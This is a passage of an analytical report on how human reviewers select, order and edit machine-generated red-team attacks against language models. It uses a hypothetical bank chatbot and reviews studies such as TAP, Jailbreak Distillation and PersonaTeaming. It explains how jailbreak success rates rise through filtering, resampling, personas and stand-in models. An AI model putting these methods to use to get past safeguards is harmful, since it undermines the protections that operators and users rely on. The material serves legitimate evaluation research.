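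The experiment doesn't prove that the new ordering was responsible for the extra bugs, because Khani and Ribeiro don't report what the same additional effort with AdaTest would have found. They did test the ordering separately by replacing the generator with a fixed pool of examples and retraining a model on the ones each method picked. On two concepts from logic, average accuracy after ten rounds was 91.9% with CoDev's ordering, 89.6% with random picks and 91.6% with uncertainty sampling, an older method that picks the examples with the least confident predictions. Ordering therefore made a difference, but CoDev's ordering and uncertainty sampling nearly tied. This test also measured the retrained model's accuracy rather than the number of failures a reviewer would find.

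A pilot with four users suggests that a better time to stop is when people can no longer decide what the correct output is. The users reached this point after five to seven rounds, when the disagreements were mostly about borderline cases of each concept. The bank would reach it when every remaining candidate draws a reply like "I'll ask a colleague to look at the fee" and staff can't agree whether that counts as promising a refund. A clearer policy might settle that question, but generating more candidates won't.

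### What the reviewer sees

A team that builds its own review screen has to decide whether to show the target's reply alongside each candidate. Without the reply, reviewers will sometimes discard a message that would have succeeded. Showing it prevents that mistake but can distort their judgment of the candidate. They may overrate a poor test that drew a startling reply, or dismiss a good one that drew a polite refusal. One compromise is to hide the reply until the reviewer has decided whether the candidate is in scope and valid. This adds a click, but it also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before knowing the outcome.

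The order of the list matters at least as much, because people rarely read to the end. In AdaTest, for example, users typically inspect only the first few of about 100 suggested tests. A simple option is to sort by likelihood, the probability that the attacker model assigns to its own text. This needs no queries to the target, but it puts the most typical messages first, so the bank's staff would probably read many fluent, similar complaints about overdraft fees.

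Sorting by expected failure, as AdaTest does, uses the reviewer's time better if the score is sound. If it isn't, its mistakes affect which candidates the reviewer sees. The crude judge that looks for the word "refund", for example, will rank a reply that promises to "put the money back" at the bottom of the list, where nobody will see it. Adding a few random candidates from lower down to each screen would give the reviewer some chance of noticing such mistakes, much as CoDev includes cases on which its two models agree. Seeing the score may also sway the reviewer's judgement, which is a reason to sort by it without displaying it.

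### Four separate criteria

Ribeiro and Lundberg's users accept tests that are valid, high-scoring and within the topic, and the first user study also excluded near-duplicates from its count. Each of these four criteria requires a different judgment from the reviewer.

- **In scope:** the candidate concerns a topic, format and kind of user that the team has decided to test.
- **Valid:** if the target gives the reply that the test counts as a failure, it really will have broken a rule.
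- **Not a duplicate:** the team doesn't already have a candidate that tests the same weakness.
- **Likely to succeed:** the target will probably give a reply that the judge flags.

Keeping these criteria separate is more useful than replacing them with a single rating of how good the attack is. For example, the bank's staff might get the following four candidates, each meeting three of the criteria.

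| Candidate | In scope | Valid | Not a duplicate | Likely to succeed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands the return of a mortgage fee | no | yes | yes | yes | Drop it, or reconsider the scope |
| Asks what the refund policy is | yes | no | yes | yes | Reject it and check the judge |
| Claims again that a branch employee approved the refund | yes | yes | no | yes | Keep only the best version |
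| Asks plainly, in Spanish, for a fee to be returned | yes | yes | yes | no | Send it anyway for coverage |

A combined score of three out of four would treat them all the same, although only the last clearly belongs in the test. It would also hide disagreements between reviewers. If one reviewer thinks a candidate is invalid and another thinks it is a duplicate, both give it three, and the bank records agreement. With separate answers, the bank could see that the first reviewer has a question about the policy and the second remembers an earlier message.

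The criteria shouldn't carry equal weight either. An invalid candidate is useless, and it does more harm if it is likely to succeed, because the results will then record a failure that the target didn't really have. Scope and validity work best as requirements, with likelihood of success used only to decide which of the remaining candidates to send first. That likelihood can change whenever the target does. Duplication depends on what the team has already kept, so a reviewer can't judge it from a single message. Software can help by showing the most similar kept candidates alongside each new one.

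### Accepting, editing and rejecting in PyRIT

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red teaming generative AI, has a component that lets a user review each message from the attacker model before it reaches the target. According to Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Converter*, the user can send the message unchanged, edit it or run it through a converter, a function that changes the text, for example by translating it or randomly capitalising letters. In the documentation's example, an attacker model converses with a chatbot to get instructions for check fraud, and the user reviews every turn. Unlike in AdaTest, the user chooses before the target replies.

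The listed choices don't include rejecting a message. That is understandable in a conversation, since the attacker has to send something next and the user can always overwrite a bad message completely. But a team that wants to know how many of the generator's candidates were unusable, and why, will have to record rejections itself. The component also presents messages one by one during the conversation, which makes it hard to compare alternatives or spot duplicates.

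Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Scoring* describes a separate PyRIT component for scoring prompts or responses by hand when automated scoring is unreliable, so CSET's finding that none of the tools it surveyed supported human scoring does not hold for every tool. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Scoring with Gradio* carries a notice that release 0.13.0 will remove the browser-based version, and it directs users to CoPyRIT, a newer graphical interface. Because these components change quickly, a team would be wise to write down its review procedure independently of the software.

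### Instructions for reviewers

That written procedure can affect the results. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples of the target behavior and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an attacker model can imitate an example, while a definition may make a refusal more likely. But the instructions came from five exercises, and the experiment didn't vary examples and definitions independently of them, so other differences between the exercises could be responsible.

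The result for definitions probably doesn't apply to human reviewers. A lower success rate is a drawback in instructions for writing attacks, but reviewers need a standard to judge validity. The result for examples is more of a concern, because reviewers may start to favour refund tricks if the bank's instructions illustrate a good candidate with three of them. This is only a plausible guess, since Feffer and colleagues tested no human reviewers, but they do cite crowdwork research in which the clarity and framing of instructions affected how consistently people worked.

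A cautious team could define each of the four criteria in a sentence and give examples of accepted and rejected candidates from several topics. Before the main review, it could also have two people review the same 50 candidates using different wordings of the selection instructions, then swap wordings for another 50 to separate the effect of the wording from that of the reviewer. The final wording belongs next to any published success rate because it determines which attacks the rate includes.

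### Kept candidates as seeds

Any test a reviewer keeps in AdaTest can end up in the next prompt, so a careless choice can affect later tests too. The software picks seven tests as seeds for the prompt, mainly by failure score. It adds random noise to the scores and skips a quarter of the tests at random so that one early success doesn't dominate every prompt. It also penalises tests that closely resemble those already picked. The strongest seeds go at the end of the list, where they most influence what the model writes.

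When a user moves a group of tests into a subtopic, the software also largely stops using them as seeds for the parent topic in the next round, because someone has already explored that area. The bank's staff could move their refund tricks into a subtopic and get suggestions about other kinds of complaint without deleting anything. If they later want more refund tricks, they can ask for them within that subtopic.

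A kept candidate can be used both as a record of a failure and as a seed, meaning a model for new attacks, but it may suit only one of these uses. An attack that almost worked can be an excellent seed, but it doesn't belong in a list of failures. The seventh version of a successful trick can go in that list but adds nothing as a seed. Separate tick boxes would let the reviewer mark which use they intend.

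Seeds can also carry a bias that the reviewer hasn't noticed. Khani and Ribeiro simulated this with product reviews, starting from ten examples in which every review mentioning battery life was positive and every one mentioning skin was negative. Retraining a classifier on more reviews with the same bias lowered its accuracy on an unbiased mix from 82.6% to 80.7%. Using CoDev instead raised it to 94.5%, because the generator began to produce the missing combinations, on which the two models disagreed. A highly accurate classifier stood in for the human user, so the labels were cleaner than a real reviewer's would be. Still, the comparison suggests that software can make up for a poor starting set by how it uses the seeds, at least over five rounds. Over many more rounds, reuse can make the attacks less varied.

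Tests kept from one target can also be a starting point for testing another. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the tests they had collected from Microsoft's classifier on Google's, and most topics revealed failures immediately. The immigration topic revealed none, but one round of new suggestions found several. They added these to the topic and ran it on Amazon's classifier, which passed every test, but one more round of suggestions found related failures. A bank that switches its chatbot to a new model should expect something similar, so if the new model passes all the old attacks, the bank should generate at least one new round from them before concluding that the problem is gone.

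## How much selection raises the success rate

Three numbers determine how far discarding weak candidates raises the attack success rate. Let $p$ be the share of the attacker model's candidates that would succeed if the team sent them all. Let $s$ be the share of those would-be successes that the reviewer keeps, and $f$ the share of would-be failures that the reviewer keeps. A fraction $ps$ of all candidates then gets past the reviewer and succeeds, while a fraction $(1-p)f$ gets past and fails. The success rate among the candidates that the team sends is therefore

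$$\text{ASR}_{\text{selected}}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose 5% of the messages the bank's attacker model writes would get the chatbot to break a rule, and a reviewer keeps 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 would succeed and 950 would fail. The reviewer keeps 30 of the 50 and 190 of the 950, so 30 of the 220 messages sent, or 13.6%, succeed. The success rate nearly triples even though the chatbot hasn't changed, but the reviewer also discards 40% of the attacks that would have worked.

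The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of successes per failure. In the example, the odds go from 1 to 19 before selection to 3 to 19 afterwards. Selection multiplies them by $s/f$:

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{selected}}}{1-\text{ASR}_{\text{selected}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s}{f}.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are equal, the reviewer is guessing and the success rate doesn't change. A reviewer who triples the odds raises a 1% base rate to 2.9%, but a 50% base rate only to 75%. The same skill therefore produces a larger relative gain when most candidates are weak, so it is risky to compare the gains from selection across studies with different base rates.

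The bank's 5% and 13.6% can both be correct. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate that depends on a threat model, which includes the attacker's resources. On that view, 5% is the success rate against the chatbot for a fully automated attacker, and 13.6% is the rate for an attacker who also has a person picking the messages. Someone who reads only the 13.6% could easily mistake it for the fully automated rate.

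### When review is worth the time

Suppose the bank can send only 500 messages. Selection raises the number of successes from 25 to about 68, but the reviewer keeps only 22% of candidates and so has to read about 2,270 to find 500 to send. At 30 seconds each, that takes 19 hours. Without the limit, the bank could send all 2,270 and get about 114 successes without anyone reading them first.

Other reviewers would produce different results from the same attacker model:

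| Reviewer | Successes kept | Failures kept | Success rate | Successes from 500 queries | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 25 | 0 |
| As in the example | 60% | 20% | 13.6% | 68 | 19 |
| Very strict | 15% | 5% | 13.6% | 68 | 76 |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 9.1% | 45 | 8 |
| Guessing | 22% | 22% | 5.0% | 25 | 19 |

The very strict reviewer gets the same success rate as the reviewer in the example, but takes four times as long and discards 85% of the working attacks. A published success rate would not show this difference. The lenient reviewer has a lower success rate but discards hardly any working attacks, and adds slightly more successes per hour than the reviewer in the example.

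Whether review saves money depends on what a query costs. Let $r$ be the cost of reviewing one candidate and $q$ the cost of sending one and dealing with the reply. Without selection, each success costs $q/p$. With selection, the team has to review $1/(ps)$ candidates for each success and send a fraction $ps+(1-p)f$ of them. Comparing the two costs shows that selection is cheaper when

$$r<(1-p)(s-f)\,q.$$

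In the example, the right-hand side is $0.38q$, so a 30-second review saves time only if a query takes up more than about 79 seconds of the reviewer's time. For the very strict reviewer, the threshold is more than five minutes. The success rate depends on the ratio of $s$ to $f$, and the saving depends on the difference between them, so a reviewer can do well on one and badly on the other.

Real labour costs put the threshold fairly high. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven expert red teamers spent 144 hours trying to slip malicious instructions past AI agents, which cost about $20,000, or $139 an hour. At that rate, 79 seconds of an expert's time costs about $3. A short exchange with a chatbot normally costs far less, so paying experts to save queries would usually waste money.

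Selecting for likely success makes sense when queries are scarce, slow or risky. A vendor may cap the number of messages, or the target may be an agent that takes ten minutes over each task. Failed attempts may also trigger alarms or get the test account suspended. Selection can also help when no automated judge is good enough and someone has to read every reply. Each query then takes a minute or two of human time, even when the software is free, so screening short candidate attacks can save time by reducing the number of long transcripts to read.

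Selection helps less when the danger comes from successful attacks. If the bank's chatbot can issue real refunds, choosing the messages most likely to get one doesn't make each success any safer, and the bank needs a test copy of the chatbot instead. When queries are cheap and harmless, the reviewer is more useful checking replies than selecting messages.

### Suggested questions for crowdworkers

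The AART paper reports no attack success rate, so it can't be used to estimate $s$ and $f$. The closest direct experiment on selection comes from reading comprehension. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlight the words that answered each one. The target model answered each question by selecting text from the same passage. An attack succeeded if the question was valid and the target got it wrong.

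In most settings, workers could ask a generator for a suggested question and then approve, modify or reject it. The generator was BART, a language model the team had fine-tuned to write a question for a given passage and answer. The team compared three ways of ordering the suggestions: by the generator's likelihoods, by how little the target's answer overlapped with the intended one, and by how low the target's confidence was. In some settings, the answer was also suggested.

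The study had 20 settings, with 2,000 validated examples in each. The team randomly assigned workers to settings and paid them equally, apart from a bonus in some settings for each question that fooled the target. Three other workers checked whether each question was valid. The main measure was the *validated error rate*, the share of questions that were valid and that the target answered wrongly.

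The table below shows five settings in which workers could see the target's answers and earn the bonus. The settings with a generator used one trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier models.

| Help for the worker | Median time per question | Validated error rate | Time per validated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s |
| Suggestions ordered by likelihood | 54.2 s | 3.09% | 2,458 s |
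| Suggestions ordered by target uncertainty | 72.1 s | 5.20% | 1,776 s |
| Suggestions ordered by target failure | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 1,262 s |
| Ordered by target failure, with suggested answers | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s |

The time needed for one validated success fell from 81 minutes to 11, mostly because the target's error rate rose fivefold. The median time per question fell by 28%. The paper's abstract reports a speed-up of over 30% and a fivefold improvement in fooling the target, but no single setting achieved both when compared with unaided workers who were also trying to fool it. The fastest setting in which workers tried to fool the target took 38.5 seconds per question, ordered suggestions by likelihood, and had an error rate of 5.63%.

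Other settings, which used a generator trained only on ordinary reading-comprehension questions, help to separate the effect of the ordering from that of the workers' efforts. Some workers were offered no bonus and didn't see the target's answers, so they had no particular reason to write hard questions.

| Suggestions | No bonus, target hidden | Bonus, target's answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 1.86% |
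| Ordered by likelihood | 0.62% | 2.25% |
| Ordered by target failure | 4.02% | 4.66% |

Without the bonus, workers who could approve, edit or reject ordinary suggestions fooled the target no more often than workers who wrote everything themselves. Reordering the suggestions raised the rate more than sixfold, with the same instructions and pay. Trying to fool the target helped a lot when suggestions came in order of likelihood, but little once the software put the target's failures first. With 2,000 questions per setting, the gap between 4.02% and 4.66% is about 13 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

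The machine's ordering probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much because workers took part in every setting. Measuring the effect of human choice would have required another setting, in which the generator's questions went directly to the target and the validators without a worker's involvement. Ribeiro and Lundberg's studies of AdaTest lacked the same comparison.

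The results also combine the effects of choosing and editing suggestions. Bartolo and colleagues don't report how often workers approved, modified or rejected a suggestion, so $s$ and $f$ can't be calculated. Workers asked for an average of only 0.87 suggestions per question when the software ordered them by target failure, and 0.67 when it ordered them by likelihood. So they wrote at least an eighth of the questions in the first group and a third in the second without any suggestion, and could rarely have compared several before choosing one.

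Ranking generated questions by whether the target failed them also uses queries that the time per success doesn't include, because the software must first put each question to the target. A team limited to 500 queries therefore could not expect 9.46% of them to succeed with this method. Even with the target's earlier failures at the top of the list, more than nine in ten of the resulting questions failed to fool it. Many of the top suggestions were probably faulty questions that no one could have answered correctly, which workers then repaired or replaced, so the workers may have contributed most by making questions valid.

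A higher error rate didn't always make the questions more useful either. The team wanted to collect training data, and it trained a new model on the questions from each setting. With suggested answers, ordering by likelihood had a lower success rate than ordering by target failure (5.63% against 9.46%), but the model trained on the likelihood-ordered questions scored higher on one of the hardest tests (40.3 against 36.2).

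The task also differs from safety testing. Each question had a correct answer in the passage, and none called for a refusal. Someone choosing attacks on the bank's chatbot has to predict whether it will detect the trick and follow its policy. The experiment is better evidence about how to arrange a review screen than about how large a gain a red team should expect.

### How well people predict failures

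A reviewer can raise the success rate only by predicting how the target will respond, and there is little evidence on how well people do this. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions to fool a question-answering model, and each rated every question from 0 to 3 for confidence that it would work. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, but their ratings correlated only weakly to moderately.

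This measures agreement, and the paper doesn't report how accurate each person's ratings were. Still, people whose predictions differ this much can't all be accurate, so probably at most one of the three could reliably predict what would fool the model. If the bank's reviewers disagreed as much, the success rate after selection would depend heavily on who was on duty.

Working together also took more combined working time per success: 1,537 seconds for one annotator alone, 2,778 for two, and 4,424 for three. Romero Diaz and colleagues attribute some of the extra time to debates about whether a question would work. The three-person figure rests on only five successes, and the sessions weren't a controlled comparison, so the exact ratio means little. But a team that wants several opinions on each candidate should at least count everyone's time.

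Experts wrote 100 questions, and the software marked 45 of them as having fooled the model, compared with 1.86% for unaided crowdworkers. Expertise is one likely reason for the gap. The experts' whole task was also to fool the model, whereas the crowdworkers could earn their basic pay without doing so. The experts also skipped passages when they agreed that no question was likely to work, and they didn't record how many they skipped. The 45% therefore includes an unknown amount of selection that took place before anyone wrote a question.

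### Letting a machine filter the candidates

Automated methods allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can turn off a filter and rerun everything else. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method for finding *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

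In each round, an attacker model writes several variations of its earlier attempts. A second model, the evaluator, removes those that no longer ask for the original information. The software sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. If none succeeds, the ten highest-scoring attempts become the starting points for the next round. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the full method on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then ran it once without the off-topic filter and once with one variation per attempt instead of four.

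| Version | Requests with a successful jailbreak | Mean queries per request | Jailbreaks found per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| No off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| One variation at a time | 48% | 33.1 | 1.5 |

The last column follows from the other two. The filter nearly tripled the number of jailbreaks per query, and here the full method also succeeded on more requests. Removing candidates can't make the others work better, so Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the higher success rate comes from the limit of ten candidates per round. Without the filter, off-topic attempts could take all ten places and push out the promising ones, and the next round would then build on the off-topic attempts. Selection in a loop can therefore help partly by giving later rounds better seeds.

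Filtering out off-topic messages, as TAP does, is easier than having a person predict which messages will succeed. A message that no longer asks for the forbidden information can't obtain it, so a perfect off-topic filter keeps every message that would succeed ($s=100\%$) and discards some that would fail. The bank could likewise drop messages that have turned into ordinary questions about opening hours, and a model could probably do this filtering.

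The test used only 50 requests and one target, and the difference between 84% and 72% is just six requests. The difference in queries is much larger and is the stronger result. Generating more variations raised the success rate more than filtering did, which suggests that a team with a low success rate should also try generating more variations before hiring more reviewers.

### More attempts can look like better selection

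The 84% in TAP's results is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, so it is not the same kind of rate as the bank's 13.6%, which counts every message sent. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates usually count goals in this way, and that anyone can raise such a rate by trying more often. If each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

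$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

At the bank's 5% success rate, ten attempts at each goal would produce at least one success for 40% of goals without any selection. This would happen even if every attempt used the same message, because the target's responses vary randomly.

The main example is an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods, which scored 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 chances at each request, because its designers sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings and kept the one a scoring model rated highest. The second method had a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

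Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Resending the same messages takes little effort, so a team considering human selection should try it first. Any comparison of selected and unselected candidates also needs the same number of attempts per goal for both.

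### Selected against random attacks

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) meets that condition better than most. The researchers wanted a fixed set of 500 attacks for testing many models. They used existing attack methods, including TAP, to turn 200 harmful requests into a large pool of candidates. They tried every candidate on four small open models and used the results to choose 500. As a baseline, they picked 500 from the same pool at random. They then tested each set on ten models that were not used in the selection.

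The simplest selection method was to take the attacks that worked on the most development models. The second was to pick the best attack for each request in turn. The third combined the two by taking the best attack for each request, then filling the remaining places with the strongest attacks overall. The results for single-message attacks were as follows.

| How the 500 attacks were chosen | Success rate | Requests in the set | Requests with a success on the average model |
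|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% |
| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Best for each request | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% |

Choosing the most successful attacks raised the success rate by almost 29 points but barely changed the share of requests on which a model failed. Most of the extra successes were other ways to get the same forbidden information, and 45 of the 200 requests had no attacks left in the set. Requiring at least one attack for every request lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points and revealed failures on about 28 more requests per model.

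Going from 53.1% to 81.8% multiplies the odds of success by about four. In a separate test with conversations of several messages, the same method raised the rate from 46.0% to 77.5%, which also multiplies the odds by about four. This is somewhat more than the factor of three for the bank's reviewer in the worked example. If the factor were still four at a base rate of 5%, selection would raise the rate to about 17%, but nothing in the experiment shows that the factor would stay the same.

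No person chose any of these attacks. The method also had information that a human reviewer lacks, because it had seen how each candidate performed on four other models. When queries to the real target are scarce, testers can first run candidates on a stand-in that is easier to query. The bank could give an open model the same written instructions as its chatbot, send it all 2,270 candidates, and save the 500 real queries for those that worked. This would replace 19 hours of reading with computer time, though someone would still have to check how well the stand-in's failures matched the chatbot's.

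Selecting the most successful attacks also makes models harder to compare, because when almost every attack works on almost every model, the models' scores are close together. The random set showed a clear difference between 86.7% of pairs of models, compared with 71.1% for the set of most successful attacks. The bank would have a similar problem if it used only its strongest attacks to choose between two chatbots, since both might fail nearly every time.

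Repeated selection for success may also narrow the attacks within each topic. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs of an automated loop in which attack success rose, while attacks aimed at the same behavior became 37% to 39% less varied in meaning. The attacks drifted toward hypothetical scenarios. The figures are hard to generalize because the loss was smaller after adjusting for attack length, and the stopping point depended on the data. The runs also had no comparison group, so they can't establish that selecting for success caused the narrowing.

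### Measuring a reviewer's choices

None of these experiments compares human-selected and unselected candidate attacks on the same language model, and a limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attacks themselves rather than selecting them, and 52 counted as successful. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges, but it examines the growing use of automation and doesn't compare selected with unselected attacks.

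A team can easily measure $s$ and $f$ for its own reviewers. It generates 1,000 candidates, asks a reviewer to mark which ones to send, and then sends them all. $s$ is the share of successes that the reviewer marked, and $f$ is the share of failures that the reviewer marked. At 30 seconds per candidate, the review takes a little over eight hours. With a base rate of 5%, there would be only about 50 successes, so an estimate of 60% for $s$ would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. An estimate of 20% for $f$ would have a margin of about 2.5 points.

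If the team can't send 1,000 queries, it can send the selected candidates and a random sample of the rejected ones. In the bank's example, 2.6% of the rejected messages would have worked, so a sample of 200 should contain about five successes. That is too few for a precise estimate, but the bank would learn that its reviewer was discarding working attacks. Reading them might also show which kinds of attack the reviewer underrates.

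Both tests depend on reliable verdicts, and checking whether apparent successes are valid tends to lower the reported rate. The tests also require the reviewer to choose before seeing any of the target's replies. A team that already hides replies until then will have most of the records it needs.

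## Editing machine-written attacks and writing new ones

Reviewers who only select attacks are limited to those the attacker model has already written. In the bank's example, 50 of the 1,000 candidates would get the chatbot to break a rule, so even a perfect reviewer would find only 50. Someone who edits the candidates can also turn some of the other 950 into working attacks, including some that the model would not have written from its instructions.

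But editing is slow. Suppose an employee spends three minutes rewriting each of the 950 failures, and one rewrite in 20 succeeds. The bank gains about 48 successes, nearly doubling its total, for about 48 hours of work. In general, if an edit takes $t$ minutes and succeeds with probability $e$, each new success takes $t/e$ minutes on average, which is an hour here. The reviewer in the earlier example only chose among candidates, and increased the successes in 500 queries from 25 to 68, spending about 26 minutes per extra success. An hour may be worth spending on the first message that gets the chatbot to recommend an investment, but not on another refund promise.

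The effect of an edit is also easy to overestimate, because every edited message is another attempt, and some failed messages would work if the bank sent them again unchanged. The effects of choosing and editing are hard to separate when one person does both on the same screen, as in Bartolo and colleagues' study.

### Rewriting prompts through personas

Deng and colleagues studied both automated rewriting and human editing. Their automated method, PersonaTeaming, adds personas to RainbowPlus, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites seed prompts to fit different risk categories and attack styles.

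The researchers wrote four of these personas by hand. Two were experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a model proposed a new persona for a prompt, and a judge model rated the new and current personas from 0 to 1 on how well they suited that prompt. The software kept the new persona unless it scored lower.

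The targets were six models from the GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 2.5 families. Each run used up to 150 seeds from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the replies. The diversity score falls as the prompts share more words. The figures below are averages over the six targets.

| Rewriting method | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
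| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| With the historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| With the political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| With the yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

A few sentences of human writing therefore raised or lowered the success rate of a whole run. The best persona raised the rate by 68% with a small loss of diversity, while both hand-written personas of ordinary users lowered the rate slightly. Generated expert personas improved both success rate and diversity.

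The 0.257 is the best of four results, and a team choosing a persona in advance would not know which one to pick. The two hand-written expert personas averaged about 0.23, hardly more than the generated ones, and their prompts were less diverse. On this evidence, writing an expert persona by hand has little advantage over having a model write one, unless the team can try several and keep the best.

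The way diversity was measured may also explain part of the loss. Prompts written for one persona tend to repeat that persona's vocabulary, which lowers the score even if the ideas vary. Deng and colleagues found that prompts from the two fixed experts still differed in meaning from their seeds about as much as the baseline's did.

They suggest that a persona's motives and goals raise the success rate, while details of everyday life make the prompts more varied. The table fits this explanation, but they didn't vary motives and background separately, so the pattern could come from something else about these particular personas. The ordinary users' prompts may still add coverage despite their low success rate.

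### What practitioners did with the tool

In the user study, the 11 practitioners worked through three sessions in the same order. They spent about ten minutes rewriting three seed prompts by hand, then about ten minutes using a tool that rewrote prompts by risk category and attack style. They then spent about 30 minutes with the persona interface, where they could ask for suggestions based on their persona if they got stuck.

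In Deng and colleagues' study, participants took an average of 17.2 actions each, including 5.8 edits to persona-based prompts, 4.5 rewrites in the opening session and 3.9 rounds of writing personas. The number of further edits correlated strongly with attack success ($r=.79$), while the number of personas correlated negatively ($r=-.68$). One participant wrote four personas, made nine further edits and had four successful attacks. Deng and colleagues conclude that refining prompts seems more productive than writing more personas.

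The correlations are weak support for that advice, though it may be good. If every edit had the same chance of working, people who made more edits would still have more successes, so the correlations can't show that a thoughtful edit works better than sending the same prompt again. People may also keep editing because their early edits went well.

The negative correlation between writing personas and success adds little independent evidence. Every participant took between 15 and 21 actions, so those who used more of them on personas had fewer left for editing. If editing correlates with success, writing personas will tend to correlate negatively with it, even if personas do no harm.

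With 11 people, the estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from .35 to .94 for the editing correlation and from −.91 to −.14 for the personas correlation. Deng and colleagues reported only the relationship that looked robust in their data, which tends to favour overestimates. The paper is also inconsistent about one participant, who is listed as having no successes but is described as editing a prompt and getting past the model's safeguards. In a sample this small, correcting one person's count could move the correlation noticeably.

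Deng and colleagues also claim that interacting with the automated methods "led to more effective red-teaming overall". They support this with interviews and the correlation rather than with success rates for the three sessions. Those rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because participants had practised for 20 minutes and seen examples of other attack styles before using the persona interface. They also had three times as long with it as in the opening session, so someone who found one success by hand and three with personas would have been no faster. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order mixes the effect of the tool with practice and fatigue, and they describe their numbers as hypotheses for later studies to test.

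A stronger test would start with drafts that have already failed and split them at random. The bank could give a third of its 950 failures to an editor, return a third to the attacker model for rewriting, and resend the rest unchanged, with the same number of attempts for each. At three minutes per edit, the editor's share would take about 16 hours. If 5% of the edited messages and 2% of the resent ones worked, there would be about 16 successes from editing and 6 from resending. That would suggest a real difference but would not give a precise estimate of its size.

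### Suggestions as a source of ideas

The interviews give more convincing evidence of how the tool helped. Participants often took the general idea of a suggestion and added their own context, and several thought of situations that the suggestion hadn't mentioned. One compared the process to brainstorming and felt no need to follow the suggestions strictly. Four revised their personas after seeing what the model generated from them.

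This kind of help is easy to miss in the records. If the bank's software logs only whether an employee accepted or rejected a suggestion, it will mark a suggestion as useless when the employee ignored the wording but borrowed the idea. A short note on where each new attack came from would make the records more accurate, and would also show whether staff were copying the generator more than they realised.

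Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies and personal background. When they wrote about somebody else, they gave the character professional skills and pushed harder towards harmful content. One participant explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." A team that asks its staff to write only as themselves may get milder attacks than it needs.

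Fictional personas are easier to push but may be less realistic. One participant thought most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's political study, people wrote more believable statements for the side they agreed with, so an editor who belongs to the group might be able to fix such prompts, though Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

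### Changing one word at a time

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) timed people with and without an editing tool. The target was a small classifier meant to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors attacked it by writing a passage that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as almost certainly safe.

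Their tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements or additions from a language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractor then had to decide whether the passage still described an injury. This division of work is sensible because software can rank hundreds of words quickly, but the project had no automatic way to tell whether an edit had changed the meaning.

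The researchers ran the comparison on the original classifier and on one they had retrained on earlier attacks. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Target | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 min (16–24) | 13 min (12–14) |
| Retrained classifier | 44 min (31–67) | 26 min (24–29) |

The tool cut the time per attack by 35% on the original classifier and 41% on the retrained one. Retraining roughly doubled the time both with and without the tool, and attacking the retrained classifier with the tool took longer than attacking the original without it. A yield measured on one classifier may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

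Every success counts equally in these times, even when the injury is ambiguous. Against the retrained classifier in particular, contractors tended to submit ambiguous injuries, while Ziegler and colleagues found clearer ones with the same tool by using different strategies. A team that pays per success should expect borderline cases, since they may be the quickest to produce.

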